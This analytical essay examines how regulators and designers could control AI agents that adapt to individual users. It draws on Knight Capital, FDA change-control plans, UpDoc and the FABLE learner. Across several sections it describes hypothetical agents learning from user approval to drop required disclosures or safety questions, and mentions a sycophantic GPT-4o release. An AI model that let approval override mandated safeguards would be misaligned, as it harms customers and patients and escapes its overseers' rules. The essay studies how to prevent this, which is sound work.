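The best-known failure of these controls happened at Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The failure did not involve machine learning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the firm lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer order into smaller ones and route them to exchanges. In late July it was preparing the program for the New York Stock Exchange's new scheme for retail investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight's programmers also reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

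Originally, another piece of code counted the shares so that Power Peg would stop sending small orders once the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to a different place in the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, a technician installing the new code on eight servers missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

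When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer detected when it should stop. In about 45 minutes, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

The staff made things worse when they tried to reverse the change. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and incoming orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too, because the orders now carried a flag that had a different meaning in the old code. Rollback worked for OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, but it helps only if the earlier version is safe under current conditions.

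Several controls could have prevented or reduced the loss. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the loss. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter seven years before the loss. On the morning of the loss, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

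All of those controls depend on somebody looking in the right place. A limit on orders would have worked even if nobody knew about Power Peg. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but it did not adequately compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Its main monitoring tool showed positions but not their limits, so anyone watching had to know the limits already. The tool's figures also ran late on busy mornings.

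Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, and Knight believed that it complied. Its compliance staff had listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the SEC did not accept that this was the same as complying.

For adaptive agents, the most useful lesson from this case is probably where to place the check. If a firm screens a customer's request when it arrives and then lets the agent decide how to carry it out, the check can't catch the agent's mistakes. Power Peg also resembles an old memory stored by an agent. It did no harm for nine years, until a change elsewhere activated it. A saved note such as "skip warnings" could similarly have no effect until the firm adds a new kind of trade.

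A limit on quantity easily catches a failure like Knight's, in which software sent far too many orders. But no limit on size or price would stop the brokerage customer's agent from placing one ordinary order without showing a disclosure. The broker would need a control that blocks the order until there is evidence that the disclosure appeared. Rule 15c3-5 may require such a control if a regulation requires the disclosure before the order is entered, but is unlikely to if the disclosure is only the firm's own practice.

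### What regulators have said about agents

In the United States, the gap left by SR 26-2 lasted about seven months, until the OCC (2026) published a framework on 4 November 2026 for examiners who assess banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The framework uses the term "super intelligence", taken from an executive order, for ordinary AI systems as well as future ones.

The framework suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely humans oversee it, rather than by how advanced its technology is. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This approach suits adaptive agents better than SR 26-2's ranking by exposure and purpose, because an agent that learns to stop asking for confirmation has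 gained agency even though its technology is the same.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the rest of the OCC's framework. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document what an agent is for, which data and systems it may use, what actions it could take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Validation may take account of how fast the system changes and whether it relies on continuously updated models. The framework creates no enforceable standards, but a bank that expects an examiner to ask about these things will probably want to have an answer.

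Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that state regulators supervise about 79% of American banks and that in September their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI. Some state attorneys general want more than guidance and have appealed to Congress. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their appeal with the federal agencies' decision to leave AI agents out of their model guidance.

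In its warning about agents that exceed their authority, FINRA suggested that brokers track what agents do, decide where a person has to be in the loop, and restrict what agents can do. It also said that badly designed reward functions could lead an agent to pursue results that harm investors. That is close to the problem of learning from approval, although FINRA did not discuss users' preferences as the source of the reward. The SEC has been less specific. Its examination priorities for 2026 include whether firms have adequate procedures for supervising their use of AI, including in trading. Its rule 15c3-5 applies to an order whether a person, a conventional program or an agent produced it.

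Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan new rules for AI and would rely on existing duties, including the personal accountability of senior managers. In January 2026 the FCA opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance over the longer term, including through AI agents that act for consumers.

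The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has gone further towards a common framework. In November 2025 it consulted on guidelines for AI risk management that explicitly include AI agents. MAS proposed that every financial institution keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. The American guidance also starts with an inventory, but Singapore's would include agents.

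### One assistant, a million versions

When a firm lists a model in its inventory, it assumes that the name refers to a single method. A credit model gives each borrower a different answer, but it calculates every answer in the same way, so a validator who has checked the method has checked it for everyone. An assistant that has learned from each customer may follow different steps for two customers who ask for the same trade. Its purpose is also hard to state. According to the Federal Reserve, a sound model begins with a clear statement of its purpose, but *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots.

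The firm could give every customer's version its own entry, but reviewing them all would take a large staff. Suppose a broker has a million customers and each customer's agent saves ten notes a year. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each note and works 1,800 hours a year can read 21,600 notes, so the broker would need more than 460 reviewers. Most notes would be about minor matters such as the length of summaries, and the reviewers would probably have stopped paying close attention by the time they reached an important one.

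Or the firm could enter the assistant once and treat what it learns as customer data. This is cheaper and probably closer to what most firms would do by default. But the entry would not change when an agent learned to drop a disclosure. Average compliance rates would not help much either. If the agents of 2% of customers stopped showing the disclosure, the firm would report 98% compliance, while those customers might never see it again. In its framework, the OCC recognises this difficulty and, as Morrison Foerster notes, suggests that banks monitor rare, harmful events as well as average performance.

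Jin and colleagues' component estimates a score statistically, so it comes fairly close to SR 26-2's definition of a model, but the guidance does not cover the language model that the component steers. Under a literal reading, a bank might have to validate the component, which chooses how long a reply should be, but could rely on its general practices for the language model, which writes the reply. The agencies presumably did not intend this, and a bank could argue that the component is also excluded because it belongs to an agentic system.

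Certavixx Technologies, a vendor, made a more promising suggestion in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It proposed that firms govern the whole system that makes and acts on decisions, including the model, prompts, memory, tools, permissions and the points where people decide. Certavixx has a commercial interest in how firms buy governance, but its proposal addresses the right difficulty. One entry could then state what kinds of notes the memory may hold, which actions they may influence and which steps they may not affect. A note within those limits would count as normal use of a validated system, and anything outside them would be a material change.

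The validator would then test the boundaries without having to read each customer's notes. For the brokerage agent, the validator could fill the memory with the most difficult entries anyone can think of, such as "this customer never wants to see a warning", and check that the disclosure still appears before the order.

Changes inside the boundaries can still add up across customers. SR 26-2 asks banks to consider risk in aggregate, including when several models depend on the same assumptions or data, and a million agents that share one learning method are an extreme case. If most customers dismiss the same explanation of fees, most of the agents will learn to shorten it, and each change will look too small to review. The effect on customers is the same as if a programmer had shortened the explanation for everyone, which any bank would recognise as a material change. To catch such a change,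 the firm would have to count the agents that had learned it and revalidate the shared system once the number passed a threshold.

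## The case for approving future changes in advance

To get changes to a device approved in advance, the maker states what it will change, how far the changes may go and which tests each new version must pass. The regulator reviews that statement once, and the maker can then make the changes without asking again. This treats future versions of the device much like the settings of a monitor's volume control, whose whole range the maker can test before sale.

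Approving changes in advance addresses the complaint that makers of locked software leave a failing model in service while they wait for clearance. It also keeps most of the benefits of locking, because every new version has to pass tests that the regulator accepted. However, it only works for changes that someone can foresee, and much of what an agent learns from its users is valuable because it was unexpected.

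### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, or PCCP, in a discussion paper in April 2019. It originally had two parts, "pre-specifications" and an "algorithm change protocol". According to a webinar transcript, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2023), the agency later gave both parts plainer names and made the assessment of each change's impact a third part. In a January 2021 action plan, the agency committed to developing the idea further.

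Congress wrote PCCPs into law in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If a change is consistent with an authorised plan, the maker does not need to file a new 510(k), or a supplement if the device is under premarket approval, a separate and more demanding route to market. Section 515C covers all devices, with or without AI. It lets the FDA require performance standards for the changes, labelling that reflects them, and notification if the device does not work as the plan intended.

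The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and the final text on 4 December 2024. According to the FDA's webinar transcript *Final Guidance* (2025), the agency widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general and clarified which kinds of submission can establish a plan. Healthcare Dive found the final text largely consistent with the draft, apart from a new section on version control.

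The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), reissued on 18 August 2025 according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The reissue seems to have changed little of substance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts and six worked examples as the December text, with a flowchart on the same page.

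Makers do not have to use a PCCP, and the guidance is not binding, but they must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. If a maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it.

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each change the maker plans and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of camera, and improving results for a group of patients the device already serves. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device.

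The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The maker keeps the test data apart from the training data, specifies what will trigger retraining and sets the acceptance criteria beforehand. If a new version fails for a reason the plan covers, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The protocol also covers what to tell users, how to monitor the device after release and, where applicable, when to return to an earlier version. The FDA suggests a table that links each planned change to its methods, so a change without a test method would leave an empty cell.

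To catch gradual drift, the tests should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version.

In the impact assessment, the maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o shows why the combined effect matters, since each of its changes had looked beneficial alone.

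### Deciding on each later change

Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker checks any significant change against it. If the description lists the change, and the maker followed the protocol's methods and met its specifications, the maker documents the change and releases the new version.

A change that the description does not list falls under the FDA's ordinary rules for changed devices, which may not require a submission if the change is minor. A listed change will probably need a new submission if the maker could not follow the protocol. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings planned to retrain its model for patients with a particular condition. The description listed this change, but the maker had to use a different reference standard (the benchmark for a correct answer) from the one in its protocol, so the change needed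 a new submission.

Amending the plan generally requires a submission too. A maker therefore can't relax an acceptance criterion because the latest version has missed it.

### Fewer false alarms in intensive care

In another FDA example, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient's condition becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. The retrained model's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

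The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose that the original detects 95% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. If s₀ is the sensitivity of the original and s₁ that of the retrained version, the maker has to show that

s₁ − s₀ > −0.02

The whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie above −2 percentage points, so a good average is not enough. Suppose the retrained version detects 94.5% of emergencies in the test. It passes if the interval runs from −1.5 to +0.5 points. If the maker tested fewer patients and the interval runs from −3 to +2 points, the version fails even though its average is the same.

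In the FDA's first scenario, false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The maker updates the labelling, informs users and documents the change, without a new submission. In the second scenario, the maker finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to add this to the device's stated uses. The plan contains no methods for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission before adding this use, even though it might save more lives than the planned improvement.

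The robot maker that widened a safety limit to reduce false alarms needed a new 510(k) for a very similar change. With a plan, it might have gotten permission in advance. The alarm example is also a good model for the diabetes patient who wants fewer questions. In it, a maker can interrupt people less often once it has shown that the device still catches nearly all the dangerous cases.

### Automatic updates and local changes

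The FDA's guidance covers both manual and automatic updates. An update is manual if a person has to do, review or decide something before it takes effect. It is automatic if software puts it into effect without any such human step, a process the FDA also calls continuous learning. The agency promises only to consider plans with automatic updates, and notes that they add complexity. It suggests that makers limit what an automatic update can do and discuss the plan with the agency before they apply.

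The maker must also state whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between them. The plan must describe the conditions that justify a local change, which may be tailored to one hospital or even one patient. In the 2023 webinar, Matthew Diamond of the FDA said treatment devices could learn to adapt to "individual users' particular characteristics and needs". FDA policy therefore does not rule out an insulin agent that adjusts itself to each patient.

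But a patient's needs, such as larger text for failing eyesight, can differ from their preferences. A patient who finds the safety questions tedious may need them as much as anyone. The guidance calls for changes that maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, so user satisfaction alone would not be enough.

Local changes also complicate record-keeping. The labelling should reflect the version each user has, and a device that carries a unique identifier needs a new one for each new version or model. A maker could manage this for a few hundred hospitals, but if an agent changes every week for each of 50,000 patients, it is hard to say what counts as a version. In the FDA's ventilator example, the model varies by hospital rather than by patient. The maker retrains and revalidates the model, then installs the result only at the sites where it applies.

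### What the FDA has authorised

The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) reported that the FDA's public list contained more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices in July 2025, up from 950 in August 2024. The list includes devices with and without a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), so these totals are only an upper limit on the number with plans. The FDA records in its entry for a 510(k) whether it authorised a plan, so readers can check devices one at a time.

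There is little evidence that any authorised plan lets a device update itself in use. When the final guidance appeared in December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as locked. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (August 2026) seemed to report an exception. It claimed that GE HealthCare could now deploy new models "automatically" for MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, its software for planning radiotherapy.

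On 27 March, the FDA (2026) cleared MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, software that outlines organs on CT and MR scans, along with its predetermined change control plan (PCCP). AuntMinnie's *GEHC nets FDA clearance for MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0* describes the plan as a framework for introducing updates without a separate clearance for each. The planned changes are new models for CT and MR scans, new models for a type of scan made on certain radiotherapy machines, retraining on better data, retraining with a network design that the FDA has already cleared, and applying existing CT models to the new type of scan. The company intends to add specific models and outlines in future versions. It can do all of this between releases, and none of it requires the software to learn at the hospital where it runs.

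Yesil Science also exaggerated the delay that the plan removes. It wrote of a "multi-year regulatory lag", but the FDA received the application for the previous version, which had no PCCP, on 7 January 2025 and cleared it on 3 February. A plan saves a maker less time when the ordinary review is this quick.

The planned tests show how much depends on the choice of comparison. One of the company's measures is the Dice score, which compares the software's outline A with a reference outline B:

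Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| is the area or volume inside outline A, and A ∩ B is the region inside both outlines. A perfect match scores 1. If the company has already released a newer model that outlines the same organ, it will test the next model for non-inferiority against that one. Suppose each model may score up to 0.02 below the last. Five updates could then lower the score by 0.10 even if each one passed its test. The FDA's guidance recommends also comparing every version with the original, which would reveal the cumulative decline.

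Yesil Science was better justified in warning that hospitals now have to rely on the developer's own validation. The FDA reviews the method beforehand and can inspect the records later, but it does not see each version's results before patients are exposed to it. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such plans encourage innovation while keeping devices safe and compliant. Whether they do depends heavily on the maker's quality system, because a careless maker with an authorised plan can release a bad version sooner than if it had to wait for clearance.

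### Clinical software outside device law

Some clinical agents cannot have a PCCP because the law does not treat them as medical devices. Under section 520(o) of the same Act, decision-support software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

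The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It had previously considered software a device if it offered a single recommendation rather than a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

The insulin agent is still a device under these rules because it advises a patient. An assistant that helps a doctor choose between blood-pressure drugs and shows its reasons may well be exempt. If it is exempt, its developer needs neither a 510(k) nor a plan, and can let it learn from the doctor without telling the FDA.

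But learning could bring the assistant back under device law. If the doctor always picks the same drug, the assistant may stop showing the alternatives. The FDA's new leniency does not cover offering a single recommendation when several are appropriate. Or the assistant may rank the drugs using a hidden note about the doctor's habits, and then the doctor can no longer review the whole basis for the ranking. The developer would not have changed any code and might not know that the product's legal position had changed.

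### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act deals with learning systems more directly than section 515C. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

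The principle is almost the same as the FDA's, but who approves the plan may differ. An independent organisation called a notified body assesses most medical devices that contain high-risk AI. Systems that score people's creditworthiness are also high-risk, but the provider normally assesses them itself. A credit-scoring company can therefore write and approve its own plan for future changes, subject to later checks by the authorities. The British and American expectation that someone independent should challenge a bank's model is stricter on this point.

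Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. This is relevant to agents that learn from approval, because an agent that asks fewer questions receives fewer reports of problems, and so has even less evidence that it needs to ask.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied these obligations from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's "digital omnibus" package, proposed in November 2025, postpones those dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The high-risk list does not include ordinary brokerage or opening matters at a law firm, so of the three hypothetical agents, only the patient's is likely to come under Article 43(4).

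### How well a plan fits an agent's memory

A PCCP covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. Most preferences an agent learns are far too minor to need one, so a plan is neither needed nor available for them. For example, the FDA has no reason to review a change an agent makes after learning that a patient likes short sentences.

The maker's ordinary change control still applies below the threshold, so a learned preference outside the maker's tested range would be an unapproved design change.

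A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) would be useful for the few learned changes that affect a safeguard, such as how often the insulin agent asks about low blood sugar. But a plan has to list specific changes and a test for each, so it can't cover free-text notes, which nobody can list beforehand.

Defenders of advance approval can reply that the maker does not have to predict the notes. It can decide what the memory is able to hold. Suppose the insulin agent has no free-text notes, only four fields:

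| Field | Permitted values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese | 4 |
| Text size | normal, large, very large | 3 |
| Layout | one screen, separate screens | 2 |
| Order of the three safety questions | any | 6 |

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 6 = 144 combinations, and the maker can test all of them. No field can hold "this patient is always fine", so the agent cannot remember it. The maker can also add numeric fields, such as a reminder time between 6 and 10 in the morning, and test the ends of the range and some points between.

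This reply is good, and it doesn't depend on a government agency. A brokerage's compliance department could approve fields for a disclosure's length and position on the screen, but no field for whether it appears.

The maker still has to test the language model that reads the fields. A model told that a patient prefers short messages might shorten the question about fainting until it no longer mentions fainting. The maker would have to check the safety questions under every value of every field, including fields that seem unrelated to safety.

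A plan is harder to write for a field that deliberately changes a safeguard. Suppose the maker wants the agent to replace the three safety questions with one combined question for patients who have had no problems for 60 days. A test like the one in the intensive-care example would have to show that the combined question detects nearly as many real problems as the original three. The reference standard must be glucose sensors or clinic visits, because patients who tap "fine" without reading would hide the failures.

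If the original questions detect 95% of problems and the margin is 2 points, a standard formula gives the number of real problems needed in each of two groups:

n ≈ 7.85 × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 1,860

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a version that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good. If a problem occurs before one dose in 200, each group needs about 372,000 doses, or roughly 1,000 patients taking one dose a day for a year. A maker with many users could manage this, but a single patient has only about two such problems a year, so the agent could never gather enough evidence from that patient alone to justify asking fewer questions.

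When the harm is rare, the FDA's allowance for changes "down to" the individual is therefore narrower than it sounds. The maker must first show, with data from many patients, that the combined question is safe for a defined group. The agent may then determine from 60 days of records whether this patient belongs to that group, but it may not treat the patient's impatience as evidence that the questions are unnecessary.

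The drawback of this approach is that the memory can hold only the kinds of information the maker anticipated. For example, a patient fasting during Ramadan may eat nothing until sunset, which is important information for an agent that asks about missed meals. An agent with free-text memory could record this the first time the patient mentioned it. An agent restricted to approved fields could not, so the patient would have to explain again before every dose until the maker added a field. Because that field could affect dosing, the maker would probably need to go back to the FDA before adding it.

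## The case for keeping the procedure outside the part that learns

An agent restricted to approved fields could not remember that a patient was fasting for Ramadan. Its designers could let it remember that, and almost anything else, if its memory could not change the dose or remove the safety questions. They would put the procedure in separate software that takes its instructions from a clinician or a compliance department. The agent would learn only about the choices this software leaves open.

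Keeping the procedure separate should make both parts easier to manage. Engineers can test the procedure as ordinary code, because it stays the same while the agent learns. The agent can adapt without waiting for approval, because a wrong guess about someone's taste does little harm. But the two parts still have to exchange facts and instructions, and the design fails if these get distorted.

### How UpDoc handles one report

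The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025. UpDoc is a prescription dose calculator for adults with type 2 diabetes, much like the hypothetical insulin agent. The company's summary, published with the clearance letter, describes a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients and a cloud program with two parts. The Conversation Service talks with patients by voice or text. The Clinical Service presumably calculates the dose, although the summary attributes the calculation only to the cloud program as a whole.

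The clinician uses the portal to set the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose and the blood sugar target. The plan also covers what to do about high or low blood sugar and related symptoms.

Suppose a patient takes 20 units of insulin a night, and the plan adds 2 units when morning readings average more than 130 mg/dL. The patient tells the app that this morning's reading was 165, last night's dose was 20 units and they have no symptoms. The Conversation Service collects these facts, and the cloud program applies the clinician's rule to them and to earlier readings. If the average is above 130 and enough days have passed since the last increase, the program raises the dose to 22 units. The clinician sets that interval, which ranges from 3 to 10 days depending on the insulin. An adjustment can't exceed 20%, or 4 units here, unless the clinician chooses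 another limit. The program can lower the dose daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

Now suppose the patient also mentions blurred vision. If the plan lists that symptom, UpDoc follows the plan, which may call for a different dose or a lock. Otherwise, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. It doesn't try to diagnose the cause in either case. The dose therefore can't rise just because nobody anticipated a symptom. Taken literally, though, the same rule would lock the software over a sore knee, and after a few such locks a patient may stop mentioning symptoms.

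In this example, a fixed rule adapts the dose to the patient. Letting the rule itself learn might add little. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a systematic review, describes a crossover trial of ABC4D, a calculator for type 1 diabetes that adapts its advice to each user. The share of daytime with blood sugar in the target range rose by 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and by 1.9 points with an ordinary calculator, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's mealtime recommendations, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's. The analysis included only 33 people, and their reluctance to follow ABC4D's advice may have concealed a benefit.

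### What UpDoc's maker may change

The FDA authorised a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* refers to six categories of change but lists five:

1. default values and clinical definitions
2. insulin products
3. dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting
4. the appearance and language of the interface
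5. ways of entering data

None of these categories covers learning from a patient's preferences, but the first affects the clinical procedure. UpDoc's maker may change the default target range for fasting blood sugar, the number of readings in an average, the maximum dose a clinician can configure, and the definitions of symptoms that the software recognises.

Each new version must keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave the core clinical decision-making unchanged. But a new definition can still change what happens to a patient. If the company added tiredness to its definition of "hypoglycemia symptoms", a report of tiredness that used to lock the software might instead trigger the plan's response to low blood sugar. Separating the procedure from the learner means that clinical experts have to review such a change and that a patient's impatience can't cause it, but the company still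 needs change control.

The plan also requires a 100% pass rate in automated tests, including regression tests, which is realistic for deterministic code. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so its maker would often have to accept a statistical margin, as in the FDA's intensive-care example. Even a perfect score covers only the cases in the test set.

### The evidence behind the clearance

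In June 2026 UpDoc (2026) announced that it had obtained FDA clearance for the first medical-device software to use "patient-facing large language models". The FDA's clearance letter, the attached summary and the decision summary refer only to voice and chat, and never mention a language model or any other kind of AI.

Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, published *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) on the day of the announcement and was unsure whether it referred to the December clearance or a newer one. Two law firms have since linked it to the December clearance, McGuireWoods in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe in a commentary. Innolitics also notes that the FDA's public record does not identify the underlying model, its version or its prompts. Outsiders can therefore learn a fair amount about how UpDoc adjusts a dose, but very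 little about how it interprets what patients say.

UpDoc tested its software and cybersecurity, and had representative patients and clinicians show that they could carry out the critical tasks safely. It did not submit a clinical study. The company argued that its product was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that patients type their readings into.

*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) provides some clinical evidence for a predecessor, from a randomised trial with 32 adults. Patients who used a voice application reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care, and took their insulin as prescribed more often (83% against 50%).

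Sharif Vakili, now UpDoc's chief executive, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that the trial used a research system that predated UpDoc, and that patients using it had about five times as many prescription adjustments as the others. This result supports applying a clinician's plan more often, but it does not show how accurately a current language model would record what those patients said.

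### Learning within a permitted action set

UpDoc keeps the procedure separate, but neither FDA document describes it learning a patient's preferences. FABLE, the small component that Jin and colleagues built around an unchanged language model, learns preferences within limits that it can't change.

For each request, the surrounding system first records the type of task and scores risk, ambiguity, the need for memory and the need for more information, each between 0 and 1. It then removes every action that is forbidden or needs a missing tool, which leaves the permitted action set, A.

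FABLE makes its choice by a method called Thompson sampling. It keeps a best estimate of the user's weights θ, together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. For each request it draws one possible set of weights at random, with likelier values coming up more often, and acts as though that draw were correct. Writing the draw as θ̃, it chooses

the action a in A with the highest value of b(c, a) + φ(c, a)·θ̃ − λ·cost(c, a)

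This is the expected-score formula with the random draw in place of the true weights. Early draws vary widely, so the agent tries different actions. As feedback accumulates, the draws cluster around the estimate and the agent settles on what the user seems to like.

After the user responds, FABLE subtracts the known part of the formula, b − λ·cost, from the feedback. It uses the remainder to update θ, so it learns only how this user differs from the default.

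### A worked example with three actions

Suppose the brokerage customer's agent can handle an order for a risky fund in three ways. It can place the order at once, or it can first show either a short or a long disclosure and ask for confirmation. The rulebook forbids placing the order at once.

Jin and colleagues' sample values give a default score of −0.12 for acting directly when the risk is high, and 0.20 for confirming first. The cost is 0.08 for a confirmation and 0.05 for a detailed reply, and this example adds the 0.05 to the cost of the long disclosure. The cost weight λ is 1. The customer's weights for placing orders at once, for confirmations and for extra length are unknown, and each starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

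The agent shows the short disclosure on ten orders, and the customer's irritation earns it a score of −0.5 each time. That is 0.62 below the 0.12 it expected. If the random noise in the scores has a variance of 0.25, each order carries four times as much weight as the starting estimate. The new weight on confirmations is

10 × 4 × (−0.62) / (1 + 10 × 4) ≈ −0.60

| Action | Average score before feedback | Average score after ten orders |
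|---|---|---|
| Place the order at once (forbidden) | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Short disclosure, then confirmation | 0.12 | −0.48 |
| Long disclosure, then confirmation | 0.07 | −0.53 |

The forbidden action now scores highest, but the filter has already removed it, so the agent keeps asking for confirmation. It can still adapt by learning which disclosure the customer minds less.

Then the broker starts to sell a new kind of risky fund, and nobody adds it to the filter. Before the ten orders, the default scores favoured asking for confirmation, but they no longer outweigh the customer's dislike of it. Allowing for the random draws, the agent would skip the disclosure on about half of its first orders for the new fund, compared with about a third if it had learned nothing. One pleased reaction would raise that share further. The filter stopped the agent from acting on the dislike but not from learning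 it, so the dislike affects the agent's choices wherever the filter does not apply.

FABLE's full version reduces this problem somewhat, because alongside the general weight for confirmations it has separate weights for different levels of risk.

UpDoc's software stops for any symptom that the plan does not list, which suggests a better remedy. The broker could require the disclosure for every product except those a compliance officer has exempted. Forgetting to exempt a product would then lead to an unnecessary disclosure, which is irritating but lawful.

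In the same example, if the designers left the forbidden action available with a 1-point penalty on its score, the agent would still choose it on about 14% of orders before any feedback.

### What the regret guarantee covers

Jin and colleagues prove a limit on FABLE's regret, the total score that it loses by not always choosing the best permitted action. If f(a) is the expected score of an action, aₜ the action FABLE chose at interaction t and aₜ* the best permitted one, regret over n interactions is

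Rₙ = Σ [f(aₜ*) − f(aₜ)]

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Rₙ grows no faster than d^(3/2)·√n with high probability, where d is the number of weights. Since √n grows more slowly than n, the average loss per interaction shrinks towards zero.

The proof assumes that the formula for the expected score is correct and that the user's true weights stay the same. Errors in the feedback must average zero and rarely be extreme. The features must be bounded, and the true weights can't be too far from the starting estimate. The surrounding system must supply a non-empty set of permitted actions before each choice. These assumptions would fail if the user's tastes changed or if the system consistently recorded politeness as approval.

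The guarantee compares FABLE with the best action that the filter allows, so it doesn't show whether the filter is right. It would hold equally well for a broker whose filter had left out every disclosure.

The bound is also too weak to predict much about one user. The paper's sample catalogue has 254 weights, which makes d^(3/2) about 4,050. FABLE can't lose more than 2 points per interaction, because scores run from −1 to 1. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound becomes tighter than that limit only after about 4 million interactions. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, so a customer might well notice an improvement much sooner, but only experiments can show that.

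The theorem strengthens the case against penalties. Its guarantee holds only if FABLE widens its random draws by a factor of √(9d·log(t/δ)), where d is the number of weights, t is the interaction number and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With three weights and δ = 0.05, the draws on the first order are about nine times as wide as in the worked example. Even a penalty of 10 points would then fail on about 16% of first orders.

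### What the agent can't learn under a permanent rule

If a rule is permanent, some preferences stay unknown. Jin and colleagues prove that feedback can reveal a comparison only if the comparison can be built from the features of permitted actions. For example, if a user permanently disables memory, FABLE can't learn which kind of memory that user would have liked.

In the brokerage example, if the filter always removes immediate orders, their weight stays at 0 and as uncertain as on the first day, unless something the customer said during setup linked it to the other weights. The agent can learn that confirmations score worse than the default, but not how the customer would have rated an order placed without one.

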